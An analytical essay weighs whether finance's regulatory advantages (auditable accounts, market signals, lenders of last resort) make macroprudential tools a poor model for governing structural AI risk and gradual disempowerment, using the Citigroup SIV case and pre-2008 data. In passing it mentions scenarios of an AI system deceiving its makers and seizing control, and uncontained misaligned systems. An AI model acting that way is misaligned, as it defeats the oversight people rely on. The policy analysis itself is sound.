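# Whether Finance's Regulatory Advantages over Structural AI Risk Are Overstated

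## Structural AI risk, macroprudential regulation and the question between them

Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how artificial intelligence changes incentives, institutions and the distribution of power, without any single system failing or being misused. Governments have dealt with a roughly similar risk in banking. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound. Afterwards they added rules to protect the stability of the financial system as a whole, which economists call macroprudential regulation. Some people who worry about slow, society-wide harm from AI take those rules as a model. Others reply that financial regulators had data, past crises to learn from, and money as a common unit of measurement, and that AI regulators lack these advantages. A counterargument is that bank supervisors before 2008 also could not see much of the risk, and that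 governments built the tools anyway.

### Harm without a culprit

Writers on AI risk used to sort harms into accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting someone, and misuse, such as a person faking a video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division misses a good deal because it considers only the last step before the harm. They use the railways of 1914 as an example. On one well-known account of how the First World War began, interlocking timetables meant that European states had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if the railways did contribute, they did so while running as their builders intended.

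Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural risks by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. If a forger had decided not to make a fake video, the video would not exist. But if a risk is structural, its level would stay about the same, because other actors under the same pressure would do what the first one did. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

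Many real cases have both technical and structural causes. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, so better cameras would not have helped. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. At the time, a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

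Definitions of structural and systemic risk vary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of many agents where no single one is at fault. It says that these risks often each need a separate approach, and its own strategy concentrates on misuse and on AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "systemic risks" for a related category, harms from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, explain that the EU's AI Act instead ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. They object that decades of research on finance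 located the risk in how the parts interact, which the size of one part cannot reveal. From here on, "systemic risk" has its financial meaning, the risk that the system as a whole stops working, as distinct from the failure of one firm.

### How people could lose influence step by step

Gradual disempowerment is the structural scenario hardest to compare with finance. In it, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive. Soldiers and police who come from the population can refuse to act against it. Firms make what households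 want because households have wages to spend; in the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence is responsible for much of what people credit to elections, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

AI delegation, which means handing work or decisions from people to AI systems, weakens the dependence of firms and the state on people. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments outperforms one that insists on human review, so its competitors do the same. As wages shrink relative to the economy, household spending has less influence on what firms produce. Tax revenue comes increasingly from AI profits, so the state loses a reason to care whether its citizens are productive or content. Rentier states, which live on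 oil or similar income, are a precedent, since they tax their people little and can listen to them less. If AI also takes over administration and policing, it replaces the officials who might have refused an order.

Structural AI risk could lead to catastrophe even if every AI system did just what its owner asked. Most scenarios of AI catastrophe, by contrast, involve a system that deceives its makers and then seizes control.

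The obvious remedies can also make matters worse. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now rely on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy onto the state, just when the state's ties to its citizens are loosening. Economic power can also bring political influence, which can then protect that power, so a loss in one area tends to spread to others. Output might grow quickly while this happens. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, from a severe one, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs because AI systems compete with them for land and energy.

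Whether any of this will happen is in dispute. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that reinforces the trend and leave out the people who would fight it. He expects organised resistance, reversals, and different paths in Europe, China and the United States. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people choosing careers, takes the risk seriously but describes its likelihood as very uncertain. Jedlička's objection is strongest against the idea of a smooth, worldwide slide. It is weaker against the claim that institutions behave worse when they need people less, for which rentier states are at least some evidence. It also leaves room for regulation, since rules that counteract a trend are the sort of opposing feedback he finds missing.

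### Why careful banks can sink one another

A bank's balance sheet lists what the bank owns, mostly loans and securities, and where the money for them came from. Most of it came from depositors and other lenders, whom the bank must repay. The rest is the owners' money, or capital. Nobody can demand capital back, so it absorbs losses first. A capital requirement obliges a bank to fund a minimum share of its assets with capital, not to keep that amount in cash.

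Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to at least 6 percent of its assets. It owns securities worth 100 and owes 94, which leaves 6 of capital. If the securities lose 1 percent of their value, the bank owns 99, still owes 94, and has 5 of capital, or about 5.1 percent. To get back to 6 percent, it can sell securities and use the proceeds to repay debt. Since 5 is 6 percent of roughly 83, it would have to sell about 16, nearly a sixth of what it owns.

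Selling is prudent for one bank and hardly affects the market. But if every bank holds the same securities and sells in the same week, buyers run short and the price drops again. If it drops by 2 percent after the first sales, each bank loses about 1.7 on the securities it kept, has 3.3 of capital left, and must sell another 26. The capital requirement drove the selling, even though no bank gambled or broke a rule.

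In *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009) argue that the older rules rested on a fallacy of composition, the assumption that the system was safe if each bank was safe. They distinguish microprudential regulation, which deals with the stability of individual institutions, from macroprudential regulation, which deals with the stability of the whole system. If a bank sells assets to restore its capital ratio, a microprudential supervisor approves, while a macroprudential supervisor also has to consider who would buy if all the banks sold.

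The best-known answer is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in credit booms and may run down in a bust, so that a first loss need not set off a round of asset sales. Regulators judge when a boom is under way partly by the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far the ratio of private credit to GDP is above its long-run trend. They also run stress tests, which estimate what a bank or the whole system would lose in a specified bad scenario. If a panic comes anyway, a central bank can act as lender of last resort and lend when nobody else will. How much of this counts as macroprudential is contested. Kress and Zhang (2024) think the post-2008 framework still focuses mainly on individual firms.

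All these tools work from what banks report, but a bank can also bear risks that do not appear among its published assets and debts, called off-balance-sheet exposures. Before 2008, many banks sponsored structured investment vehicles (SIVs), separate entities that borrowed short-term to hold long-term securities. The SIV owned the securities, but the bank had promised, sometimes only informally, to help if the SIV's lenders stopped renewing their loans. Suppose the bank with 100 of assets and 6 of capital sponsors an SIV holding 50 of securities. If the SIV's lenders leave, the bank borrows 50 to take over the securities and has 150 of assets on the same 6 of capital. Its ratio of capital to assets falls from 6 percent to 4 percent, even though no loan has defaulted.

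### What finance had and what it lacked

The case against borrowing from finance is that its tools will not carry over because AI lacks something finance had. Mehta (2026) gives examples in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which proposes bank-style buffers for the AI systems that developers use internally, a much narrower target than disempowerment. Assets on a balance sheet must equal debts plus capital, and an auditor can use that equation to catch a false entry, but no such equation holds for what an AI system can do. AI also has nothing like a lender of last resort.

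The reply is that finance once lacked this advantage too. Supervisors before 2008 had a poor view of risks like those in the vehicles, and the tools came later. Mehta lends this some support by noting that regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure how tightly large banks were connected. If finance had to build its advantage, the lack of one in AI today mainly shows that nobody has built it yet.

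The rejoinder shows that the builders of macroprudential regulation lacked some advantages at the start, but not that they lacked the same sort of thing AI governance lacks. A supervisor who does not know what a financial vehicle holds can demand a list, and somebody at the bank can draw one up. It is much less clear what information a government would request, and from whom, if it wanted to learn how far its own ministries had stopped needing citizens.

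(A separate question is whether AI could destabilise finance itself. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study that one, treating AI agents as a shared foundation beneath many institutions, so that their errors no longer stay with one firm. It is financial risk with a new cause, and financial regulators already have the job of handling it.)

### Degree or kind

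Each claimed advantage of finance should therefore be put to the same test. The difference is one of degree if more of the work that finance did, such as collecting data, gaining experience and spending money, would shrink the gap, and one of kind if that work presupposes something that is absent in the case of AI. This test was made for the present comparison and comes from neither the banking literature nor the AI literature. Its results are only as accurate as the descriptions it is applied to.

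Suppose a traveller wants to know whether her suitcase is over the airline's weight limit, but her bathroom scale is unreliable. She can reduce her uncertainty by weighing the case several times or borrowing a better scale. Now suppose she wants to know whether she has packed the right clothes, but nobody has told her where she is going. A more accurate scale would not help, because "right" has no meaning until she knows her destination.

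A difference in kind need not be permanent, since work unlike that done in finance might remove it. A difference of degree can also be large. Finance has had decades of bank reporting, and if the thing being measured changes quickly, a gap that money and time could close in principle may stay open for as long as it matters. Some cases are hard to classify. Financial regulators collected numbers but also invented measures, such as the credit-to-GDP gap, and someone who counts all invention as more of the same work will find hardly any differences in kind. It seems sensible to count inventing a better gauge for a quantity people can already identify as more of the same work, but to treat deciding what the quantity is supposed to be as a different kind of work.

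Whether finance's advantages are differences of degree or of kind matters for tractability, which is how much of a problem a given addition of effort solves. Even a problem that threatens everyone may barely respond to another hundred researchers. The tractability of gradual disempowerment is largely unknown. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and 80,000 Hours lists the possible lack of good solutions among the reasons for not treating it as pressing. If finance's advantages were mostly of degree, money and years spent on measurement should produce progress on AI too, perhaps slowly. Where a difference is in kind, the same spending will achieve little until someone supplies what AI lacks, so the first effort should go to supplying it.

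## Three views on how far the financial precedent carries over

One view is that finance's regulatory advantages were real, and another is that people overstate them. A third is that the regulatory tools may not have worked well enough in finance to be worth copying. Few writers defend any of these views in full. Most offer a premise or two while discussing something narrower, such as how to supervise AI companies.

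### Finance's advantages were real

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Macroprudential tools depend on things that finance has, including accounts that an auditor can check, market prices that respond to risk, time for officials to deliberate, and a central bank that can step in when the rules fail.
2. AI governance has no equivalent of these things.
3. So tools modelled on finance would not work on AI, or would only appear to.

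Mehta compares AI regulation with Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, but he also gives the fullest list of what the AI case lacks. He begins with the accounting equation. A bank that overstates its capital must also misstate its assets or debts, and often a borrower, depositor or other party has records that disagree. An AI developer that exaggerates how well it controls a system creates no such discrepancies. Mehta thinks any AI equivalent of bank capital would be harder to verify, even if governments monitored developers' use of computing power.

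Bank supervisors also get information from markets. When a bank looks shaky, its lenders charge more or leave, so a supervisor can learn something about its risk from its borrowing costs. AI developers have no counterparties who continually reprice the risk those developers create. Investors price their shares, but share prices reflect expected profit, which can rise along with the danger to everyone else. A higher share price might even be a sign of greater structural risk, since investors may reward a firm for replacing its staff with AI.

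Another difference is that credit booms build up over years, whereas Mehta puts the cycle of AI capabilities at weeks to quarters, which leaves AI regulators little time to judge what they are seeing. They also have no equivalent of a lender of last resort that could contain a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) once it has spread, so precautions have to work better than they need to in finance.

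Other writers add that finance is easier to inspect and to define. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, contrast AI models with the scorecards that banks traditionally used. A scorecard had a short list of factors, and their weights stayed the same for some time. A supervisor could read the list, trace each factor to the bank's documents and ask why it was there. Firms now rent AI models that keep changing. Hacker and colleagues describe financial markets as operating within fairly well-defined limits of capital and regulation. They also report Palumbo's worry that European digital law lacks the explicit mandates and sets of indicators that macroprudential regulators have. Conti-Brown, Werbach and Coglianese (2025), in *Strategies for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, see the variety of AI tools, uses and harms as the basic difficulty. The Systemic Risk Centre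 (2025), at the London School of Economics, warns supervisors against deciding that AI is "close enough" to something familiar to fit an existing framework.

These differences do not directly imply the conclusion, and Mehta does not draw it. He considers the objection that his scheme would give false assurance, because its ratios and tiers would look rigorous without the conditions that make them work. He answers that he copies what the financial tools do, not their form, and that regulators should treat his proposed measures as provisional and test them in exercises.

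This answer is reasonable for the AI systems inside a laboratory. An exercise can simulate a break-in and show that a developer with a good score failed to notice it. It is harder to think of an exercise that would expose a bad measure of how much influence people have over their government, because that would require another way of knowing how much influence people have.

### Hindsight exaggerates the advantages

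The opposing argument starts from the state of financial regulation before the crisis:

1. Before 2008, regulators lacked much of what now looks like a precondition of macroprudential regulation.
2. They built the tools anyway, and acquired many of the missing things in the process.
3. So these things were products of the reform, not preconditions of it.
4. So AI's lack of them today is no reason to think that comparable tools are out of reach.

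*Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026) describes how little information and authority financial regulators had at first. Vehicles outside the banks' balance sheets hid much of the borrowing, and people wrongly assumed that risk was widely spread. Banks' exposures to one another were opaque. Many agencies regulated the system, but none had a complete picture of it, and regulators had no way to designate the firms whose failure would bring down others. American regulators then spent a decade building defences, which Mendonca and Baily regard as a roadmap for addressing systemic risks in the AI industry.

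They overstate one point when they write that regulators had no framework at all for thinking about systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues trace the concept to financial research of the 1980s and 1990s, and its entry into policy to a 1990 report. A 1998 European directive already aimed to reduce systemic risk in payment systems. The idea therefore predates the post-2008 reform, and finance had it long before it had most of the tools.

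*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) explains why the need for particular data looks obvious only in hindsight. The financial system produces an almost unlimited number of signals, nearly all of them false alarms, and designers of macroprudential rules learn which ones matter once a crisis is under way. After 2008 it was plain that banks had kept the riskiest and the supposedly safest slices of subprime mortgage securities and had modelled them very badly. Danielsson and Uthemann think that spotting this beforehand was practically impossible. If they are right, comparing AI governance with modern finance is a little unfair, since some of the data now collected in finance is collected because of what regulators learned from that crisis.

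The accounting identity is a hard case for this argument because finance already had it before 2008. It was a real advantage, but a smaller one than it looks, because it did not help much with the risks that mattered. The equation exposes entries that contradict one another, but not risks that nobody has entered. A bank's books balance, for example, whether or not the bank has informally promised to rescue a structured investment vehicle.

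Finance's measures are also rougher than they appear, since having money as a common unit does not guarantee a good measure of stability. Capital rules weight each asset by an estimate of its riskiness, and Mehta points out that regulators have still found these estimates useful. He adds that the credit-to-GDP gap cannot distinguish a dangerous boom from a healthy expansion of lending, but gives regulators a common figure against which they have to explain their decisions in public. City AM's *Bank of England* reports that Andrew Bailey, the bank's governor, called financial stability harder to measure in a speech that also dealt with monetary policy, and said that current standards were not robust enough.

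People who accept the hindsight argument can conclude that governments need not wait for good data before making rules, because reporting rules are how regulators get good data. Mehta takes this view. He presents his reporting scheme as the infrastructure that would make it possible to measure connections between AI developers, as decades of reporting did for banks. A regulator could then see, for example, that several developers depended on the same cloud provider or training data.

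Bailey, by contrast, wants governments to understand and control powerful AI systems before they turn to regulation, Harding (2026) reports in *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. Requiring developers to report is different from restricting what they may build, and developers can refuse to give testers access to their systems unless a rule requires it.

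The decades of reporting also weaken the argument they support, because AI may change too much while comparable data build up. If usable data take twenty years to build up and AI changes substantially every quarter, AI will have gone through eighty rounds of change by the time the data are ready. Finance might have gone through two or three credit booms in the same time. This comparison is probably too harsh for structural AI risk, which depends on how fast institutions stop needing people. Ministries do not reorganise themselves whenever a developer releases a new model.

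### Most comparisons are about AI companies

Mehta, like Mendonca and Baily, applies the financial precedent to companies that make or supply AI, not to the society that comes to depend on it. Mendonca and Baily worry that AI suppliers could become a point of failure for the financial system. By one estimate they cite, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together control roughly 88 percent of the market for language models sold to businesses, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips.

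They concede that none of the post-crisis tools translates directly to AI, since banks hold financial assets that can be valued and stress-tested. But they think the logic still applies and propose three adaptations. Regulators would identify the AI providers, cloud platforms and chip makers that have become critical to finance. These suppliers would have to show that they had spare capacity and that customers could switch to a substitute, and financial firms would face limits on their reliance on any one provider. Regulators would also run stress tests for events such as the failure of a large cloud provider.

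Back-ups and limits on reliance on any one provider are sensible answers to the risk that AI services stop working, but gradual disempowerment might happen if those services keep working. A dependable back-up makes it safer for a bank to do without the staff who used to do the job by hand. A limit on reliance on any one provider spreads the bank's dependence across several providers without necessarily reducing it.

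Mendonca and Baily are two of the most confident supporters of the financial roadmap, but they do not extend it even to the neighbouring problem of jobs. They call the effect of AI on working people a "deeper and far more consequential challenge" than financial instability, and cite a World Economic Forum projection that 39 percent of workers' core skills will be disrupted by 2030. They recommend retraining that involves employers, with Denmark and Singapore as examples, but suggest no buffers or stress tests. Job loss is also only one part of gradual disempowerment.

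Others also apply financial precedents to AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited bank supervision when he proposed placing independent evaluators permanently inside AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, calls the comparison apt in an article that appeared in Arabic as *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*. He would also borrow stress tests. If AI systems gained control of a power grid or a payment system, their developer would have to prove, in scenarios it had not seen in advance, that its staff could override them or shut them down.

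*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the reasons for constant supervision in nuclear power and finance also apply to AI developers, and finds finance the more instructive of the two. According to Hindustan Times' *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*, Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, prefers the model of FINRA, a private body that regulates American brokers under powers delegated by the state. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, is warier of such bodies and concludes from finance that self-regulation can be part of AI regulation but never all of it.

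The analogy with finance does not have many supporters if we exclude people who use it for something other than structural AI risk. But none of this shows that the precedent fails for structural AI risk.

### The tools may not have worked

Both arguments so far assume that macroprudential regulation works in finance. If it does not, the precedent still shows that governments can turn an analysis of systemic risk into rules, but not that such rules reduce the risk, which they would have to do to protect people from disempowerment.

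Several writers provide evidence for this argument, though none makes it in full. According to 凤凰网, Julie Andersen Hill, a bank-regulation scholar and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, notes that supervisors have failed to prevent major bank failures, and that after a crisis critics often accuse them of having been too close to the banks. Hughes admits that officials have sometimes identified a danger and not acted on it effectively. Tarullo (2026), a former governor of the Federal Reserve, records that a congressional subcommittee chair, an official of the Government Accountability Office and a representative of the largest banks all criticised the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Banks have also gamed the rules by choosing assumptions in their own models that make their assets look less risky.

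Mendonca and Baily think the reforms have been effective, and cite a Congressional Research Service analysis that found a sharp decline in American bank failures afterwards. This evidence is weaker than it seems because it counts failures of single banks, which would probably have become rarer anyway as the economy recovered. System-wide crises are so rare that a decade without one shows little about whether the rules were responsible.

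The lesson for AI depends on whether "doubtful" means that the tools failed or that nobody can tell whether they worked. If they failed despite audited accounts and central banks, the outlook for AI is worse than the first argument suggests, because AI regulators would be attempting something at least as difficult with less to help them. If nobody can tell, the precedent gives little reason for either optimism or pessimism. A tool can also be well worth having even if crises still happen, for example if a buffer halves the cost of a crash.

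Someone might also accept that regulators started without much of the data they needed, and blame the tools' poor results on that. The lesson for AI would then be to collect the data first, which is close to the order Bailey prefers.

### What finance may have had instead

Even if the tools worked, the hindsight argument does not show that AI governance can manage without the disputed advantages. If finance built its tools without a full picture of how banks were connected, for example, then it did not need one. But finance may have had a substitute that AI governance lacks.

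Suppose that regulators can build a tool if they have either X or Y, and that finance succeeded because it had Y, though it lacked X. Its success would not show whether a field that lacks both could succeed. Similarly, a baker who has run out of yeast can make bread rise with baking soda and buttermilk, but her loaf does not show whether a baker with neither yeast nor baking soda could make bread rise.

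To support this objection, a critic has to say which advantage finance had. The most important candidate is its records. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that financial firms record every transaction and document their decisions, and that authorities can demand almost all of this material later. In 2008, the information about structured credit (securities built from bundles of loans) existed, but nobody had an overview of the market, largely because the information was held by separate firms and agencies that did not share it.

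AI developers also keep logs, so this objection is weaker for laboratory supervision than for structural AI risk. A ministry may know which tasks it has given to AI systems but have no record of how much it still needs its staff's cooperation or taxpayers' consent.

Bank regulators may also have an advantage in their legal powers. An official who does not fully understand a bank can still order a change and watch what happens. According to Hill, examiners at large American banks can halt a line of business, limit a bank's growth, force changes in its management and, in extreme cases, close the bank. The evaluators Amodei proposes could investigate and publish, but could not stop a developer from training or releasing a model. Hill calls this a fundamental difference.

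The difference in legal powers is not fundamental, because legislatures gave bank supervisors theirs and could pass a similar law for AI developers. It is harder to decide what orders such a law should authorize when the risk is structural. A supervisor can close a failing bank, but cannot close a tax authority that has automated most of its work and collects taxes more efficiently than before.

The lender of last resort may also have made up for poor information. If regulators set a buffer too low because their estimates were bad, a central bank can still limit the damage, and the regulators can correct the buffer afterwards. Starting with rough numbers is therefore much less dangerous. For gradual disempowerment, the counterpart would be an institution that could restore people's influence after they had lost it. It would have to stay under human control while people lost control of the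 institutions around it.

The 2008 crisis also gave reformers political support and at least an outline of what had gone wrong. Berkovitz, a speaker quoted in Norm Ai's *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI*, says that it is very difficult to pass legislation that anticipates problems, but "after a crisis, there's motivation." Tarullo recalls a fair degree of consensus afterward that the main regulatory cause was inadequate and outdated rules, alongside the banks' own failures of risk management. That agreement let reformers start writing new rules while there was still much they didn't know. A slow loss of influence might never produce a moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong.

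The substitutes objection shows that the hindsight argument is not valid as it stands, but the argument's conclusion may still be true. AI governance may have its own substitutes. For example, evaluators can run the same test on copies of a model thousands of times, whereas nobody could rerun a bank in 2006 to see what would break it. A success without an advantage should also make people somewhat less sure that the advantage is indispensable. Defenders of finance's advantages and their opponents both have to give reasons for their view of whether AI governance could manage without those advantages.

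### Where the views part

All sides can agree that supervisors missed a great deal before 2008 and still disagree about whether the overlooked facts were already in files that an official could have demanded, and whether anyone keeps, or could keep, comparable files on society's dependence on AI.

How much crisis experience reformers had depends on which crises one counts. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that all major financial crises grow out of the same basic weaknesses: too much borrowing, a rush for safe assets when people are frightened, and a system too complex for participants to trust one another. But the details differ each time, and regulators have to write rules about the details. Reformers had a long history to draw on if every crisis with these weaknesses counts, but very little if only those that closely resembled 2008 do. The same question arises for AI, because rentier states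 and earlier episodes of automation resemble gradual disempowerment only in some ways.

The other disagreements matter more if the tools worked. If buffers and stress tests made banking much safer, it is useful to know how little information their designers needed, but that fact is not encouraging if the tools made almost no difference.

The views also differ on what regulators would still lack if data were plentiful. Danielsson and Uthemann observe that macroprudential regulators work towards goals as abstract as ensuring financial stability, which suggests that finance never had a precise target either. Still, people can recognise a financial crisis when banks close and firms cannot borrow, and nearly everyone wants to avoid one. They would agree less about a country whose citizens are rich and content but decide almost nothing. Some would think these citizens had lost something they ought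 to have kept, and others that they had been relieved of a burden, even if both groups accepted the same statistics.

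## What supervisors could see before 2008

Before 2008, American officials could follow how much households were borrowing and roughly where the money came from. They could not see how bad many of the loans were, or which banks would have to step in if lenders stopped funding structured investment vehicles (SIVs). The hindsight argument relies on these gaps, though its critics can point to what officials did know about borrowing and its funding.

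### How seven vehicles came back to Citigroup

Citigroup managed seven SIVs in 2007. One of them, Sedna, owned $13.4 billion of assets at the end of September, according to Citigroup's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the securities regulator. Sedna had funded these assets with $5.6 billion of commercial paper, which usually falls due within months, and $7.0 billion of medium-term notes. Most of the remaining $0.8 billion presumably came from junior notes, whose buyers took the first losses and in return received what Sedna earned on its assets beyond the interest it owed its other lenders.

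Sedna could profit because long-term securities usually pay more interest than short-term lenders demand. But it had to keep finding lenders as its debts fell due. Citigroup's press release *Citi Commits Support Facility for Citi-Advised SIVs* (2007) gives average remaining maturities across all seven vehicles of 3.7 years for the assets, 10.1 months for the medium-term notes and 2.4 months for the commercial paper.

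Citigroup chose what the vehicles bought and sold but left their assets off its balance sheet. American accounting rules required a company to include such a vehicle if it was the primary beneficiary, meaning roughly that it stood to bear most of the expected losses or receive most of the expected gains. The junior noteholders would take losses first, and Citigroup had not guaranteed the other debts, so for accounting purposes the bank was only the investment manager.

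In August 2007, investors lost confidence in securities backed by American subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit records) and became unwilling to lend to investment vehicles that might hold them. Citigroup's vehicles held very few. About 60 percent of their assets were debts of financial institutions, and Citigroup reported no direct subprime exposure and only $51 million of indirect exposure. But outsiders could not easily tell, and even Accountancy Age's *Citi brings $49bn SIVs on balance sheet* described the vehicles as dealing in subprime-related securities.

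The vehicles sold assets to repay their debts, and shrank from $87 billion in August to $49 billion in mid-December, excluding cash. Citigroup also lent to them. By the end of October it had provided $7.6 billion, as Shvartsman reported in *Citigroup Gave Its SIVs $7.6 Bln*, out of the $10 billion it had committed. On 12 December it held $7.2 billion of their roughly $10 billion in outstanding commercial paper. Citigroup maintained in its annual report that it had no contractual obligation to provide liquidity before 13 December, which is hard to reconcile with the $10 billion commitment. Whether or not it was obliged to lend, it had become the vehicles' main short-term lender while their assets were still off its books.

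On 13 December, with two rating agencies considering a downgrade, Citigroup promised to support the debt that ranked ahead of the junior notes. The promise made Citigroup the primary beneficiary, so it had to bring onto its balance sheet all seven vehicles, which held $58.5 billion of assets, including cash, at the end of the year. Citigroup estimated that its main capital ratio would fall by only about 0.16 percentage points. But American Banker's *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures* reported that the bank had taken on another $25 billion of assets the same month. Investors had financed these by buying commercial paper, and Citigroup had promised to buy the paper if there were no other buyers.

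Citigroup at least published figures. *Closing data gaps to enhance systemic risk measurement*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reports what 25 large banks had disclosed by February 2008, half a year into the crisis. Only nine had disclosed the assets of their off-balance-sheet vehicles, and only nine had said how many of their mortgage loans were subprime.

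Supervisors could have demanded more information than the public got, but they had little reason to if they thought the risk had left the banks. William Isaac, a former chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, recalled in American Banker's *Regulators Demanding Clearer Picture of Risk from Banks* that "nobody had a clue where all those mortgages were being held." He said regulators thought it did not matter where the loans went once banks had sold them to investment trusts.

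### What the national accounts recorded

Officials could also see the economy as a whole, though only coarsely. In *Financial Statistics for the United States and the Crisis*, Eichner, Kohn and Palumbo (2010) examined what official figures had shown before the crisis and what they had missed. All three worked at the Federal Reserve, where Kohn was vice chairman, so they were partly judging their own institution.

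They used accounts that divide the economy into sectors and record whether each one lends or borrows on balance. A sector that saves more than it invests in things like houses and machinery can lend the difference, while one that saves less has to borrow. The table gives yearly averages from Eichner and colleagues in billions of 2005 dollars, with net lending marked plus and net borrowing minus.

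| Sector | 1980–1999 | 2000–2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Households | +199 | −189 |
| Unincorporated businesses | −66 | −48 |
| Nonfinancial corporations | −40 | −30 |
| Financial businesses | −9 | +66 |
| Federal government | −185 | −228 |
| State and local governments | −10 | −94 |
| Rest of the world | +54 | +594 |
| Statistical discrepancy | +56 | −73 |

Households lent almost $200 billion a year to the rest of the economy in the 1980s and 1990s. From 2000 to 2007 they borrowed almost $190 billion a year, mostly to buy homes, while lending from abroad grew elevenfold. Eichner and colleagues think nothing similar had happened since the Second World War, and that officials could see household debt growing more or less as it happened.

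Officials could not tell from these figures why households were borrowing more. Households might borrow more because they correctly expect higher incomes, or because lenders have stopped checking whether they can repay. Either would turn a positive figure negative. Ratios meant to detect strain did not settle the matter, because rising house prices made homeowners' debts look small relative to the value of their homes.

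### One party's debt is another party's asset

Each column in the table adds up to zero, apart from rounding, because nobody can borrow unless somebody else lends. This is why fairly poor data were usable. Suppose households report owing 100 on their mortgages, but banks report holding only 80. Somebody else must hold the other 20, so even a statistician who has never heard of an SIV can work out that a lender is missing from the figures, and roughly how large it is.

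The BIS describes how European banks had bought many American securities and by 2008 needed far more dollars than officials had expected. Suppose one of these banks reported dollar assets of 100 and dollar debts of 70. It could have bought the other 30 dollars outright with euros, but banks generally try to avoid this because they would lose money whenever the dollar fell. More likely, it borrowed euros and exchanged them for dollars through a swap, a contract to reverse the exchange later at an agreed rate.

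Nobody collected figures on how much the banks used these swaps, but the BIS could estimate the amount from the gap between the banks' dollar assets and dollar debts. Swaps tend to be short-term, so a growing gap suggested that the banks increasingly depended on dollars they would soon have to replace. The BIS concludes that data from before 2008 could have helped to identify this problem, though imprecisely. Borio (2013), a BIS economist, recalls in *The Great Financial Crisis* that BIS researchers did the calculation only after the crisis broke out.

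The accounting identity is therefore more useful across the economy than within one bank, because a debt that a bank leaves off its books probably still appears in its lender's. But an informal promise to rescue a vehicle appears in neither set of books.

The identity is also an imprecise check. The table's statistical discrepancy, the amount needed to make the sectors add up, averaged $73 billion a year from 2000 to 2007, more than twice what nonfinancial corporations borrowed. A discrepancy may come from a hidden lender or from ordinary measurement error. And the identity holds even when a borrower will never repay a mortgage.

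### What the totals left out

Eichner and colleagues identify mortgage quality as one of the two main things missing from the national figures. They draw on work by Mayer, Pence and Sherlund, who found that over three quarters of subprime mortgages made between 2003 and 2007 had a low interest rate for only two or three years. After that, the rate followed the market plus a large margin. Borrowers were supposed to refinance before then, which they could usually do as long as house prices kept rising. The median subprime loan for buying a home from 2005 to mid-2007 left the buyer owing the home's entire value. About 8 percent of subprime loans made in 2007 were at least 90 days overdue within a year.

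Companies had detailed data on mortgage borrowers that supervisors lacked, and sold it to lenders who wanted to know whom to approach with offers. Eichner and colleagues think these commercial records were the best, and possibly the only, way to see how quickly lending standards fell after 2004. They also doubt that the records existed before 2004, or that anyone would have thought them worth studying.

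The other main omission was how much the financial system relied on short-term debt. Official figures showed that asset-backed commercial paper, the market in which structured investment vehicles borrowed, grew rapidly from 2004 to 2007 and then shrank by $350 billion between August and December 2007. They did not show that riskier assets had come to back the paper, or that banks had promised very little support to some of the newer vehicles.

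SIVs were small beside the market for repos. A repo is a short-term loan in which the borrower hands over securities and agrees to buy them back later at a slightly higher price. Suppose a securities dealer borrows 100 through repos and lends 90 in the same way. American dealers reported net positions, so this dealer would have reported 10. That is a reasonable summary in quiet times, but if the dealer's lenders refuse to renew their loans, the dealer has to repay 100, and its own borrowers may not be able to repay the 90 at once.

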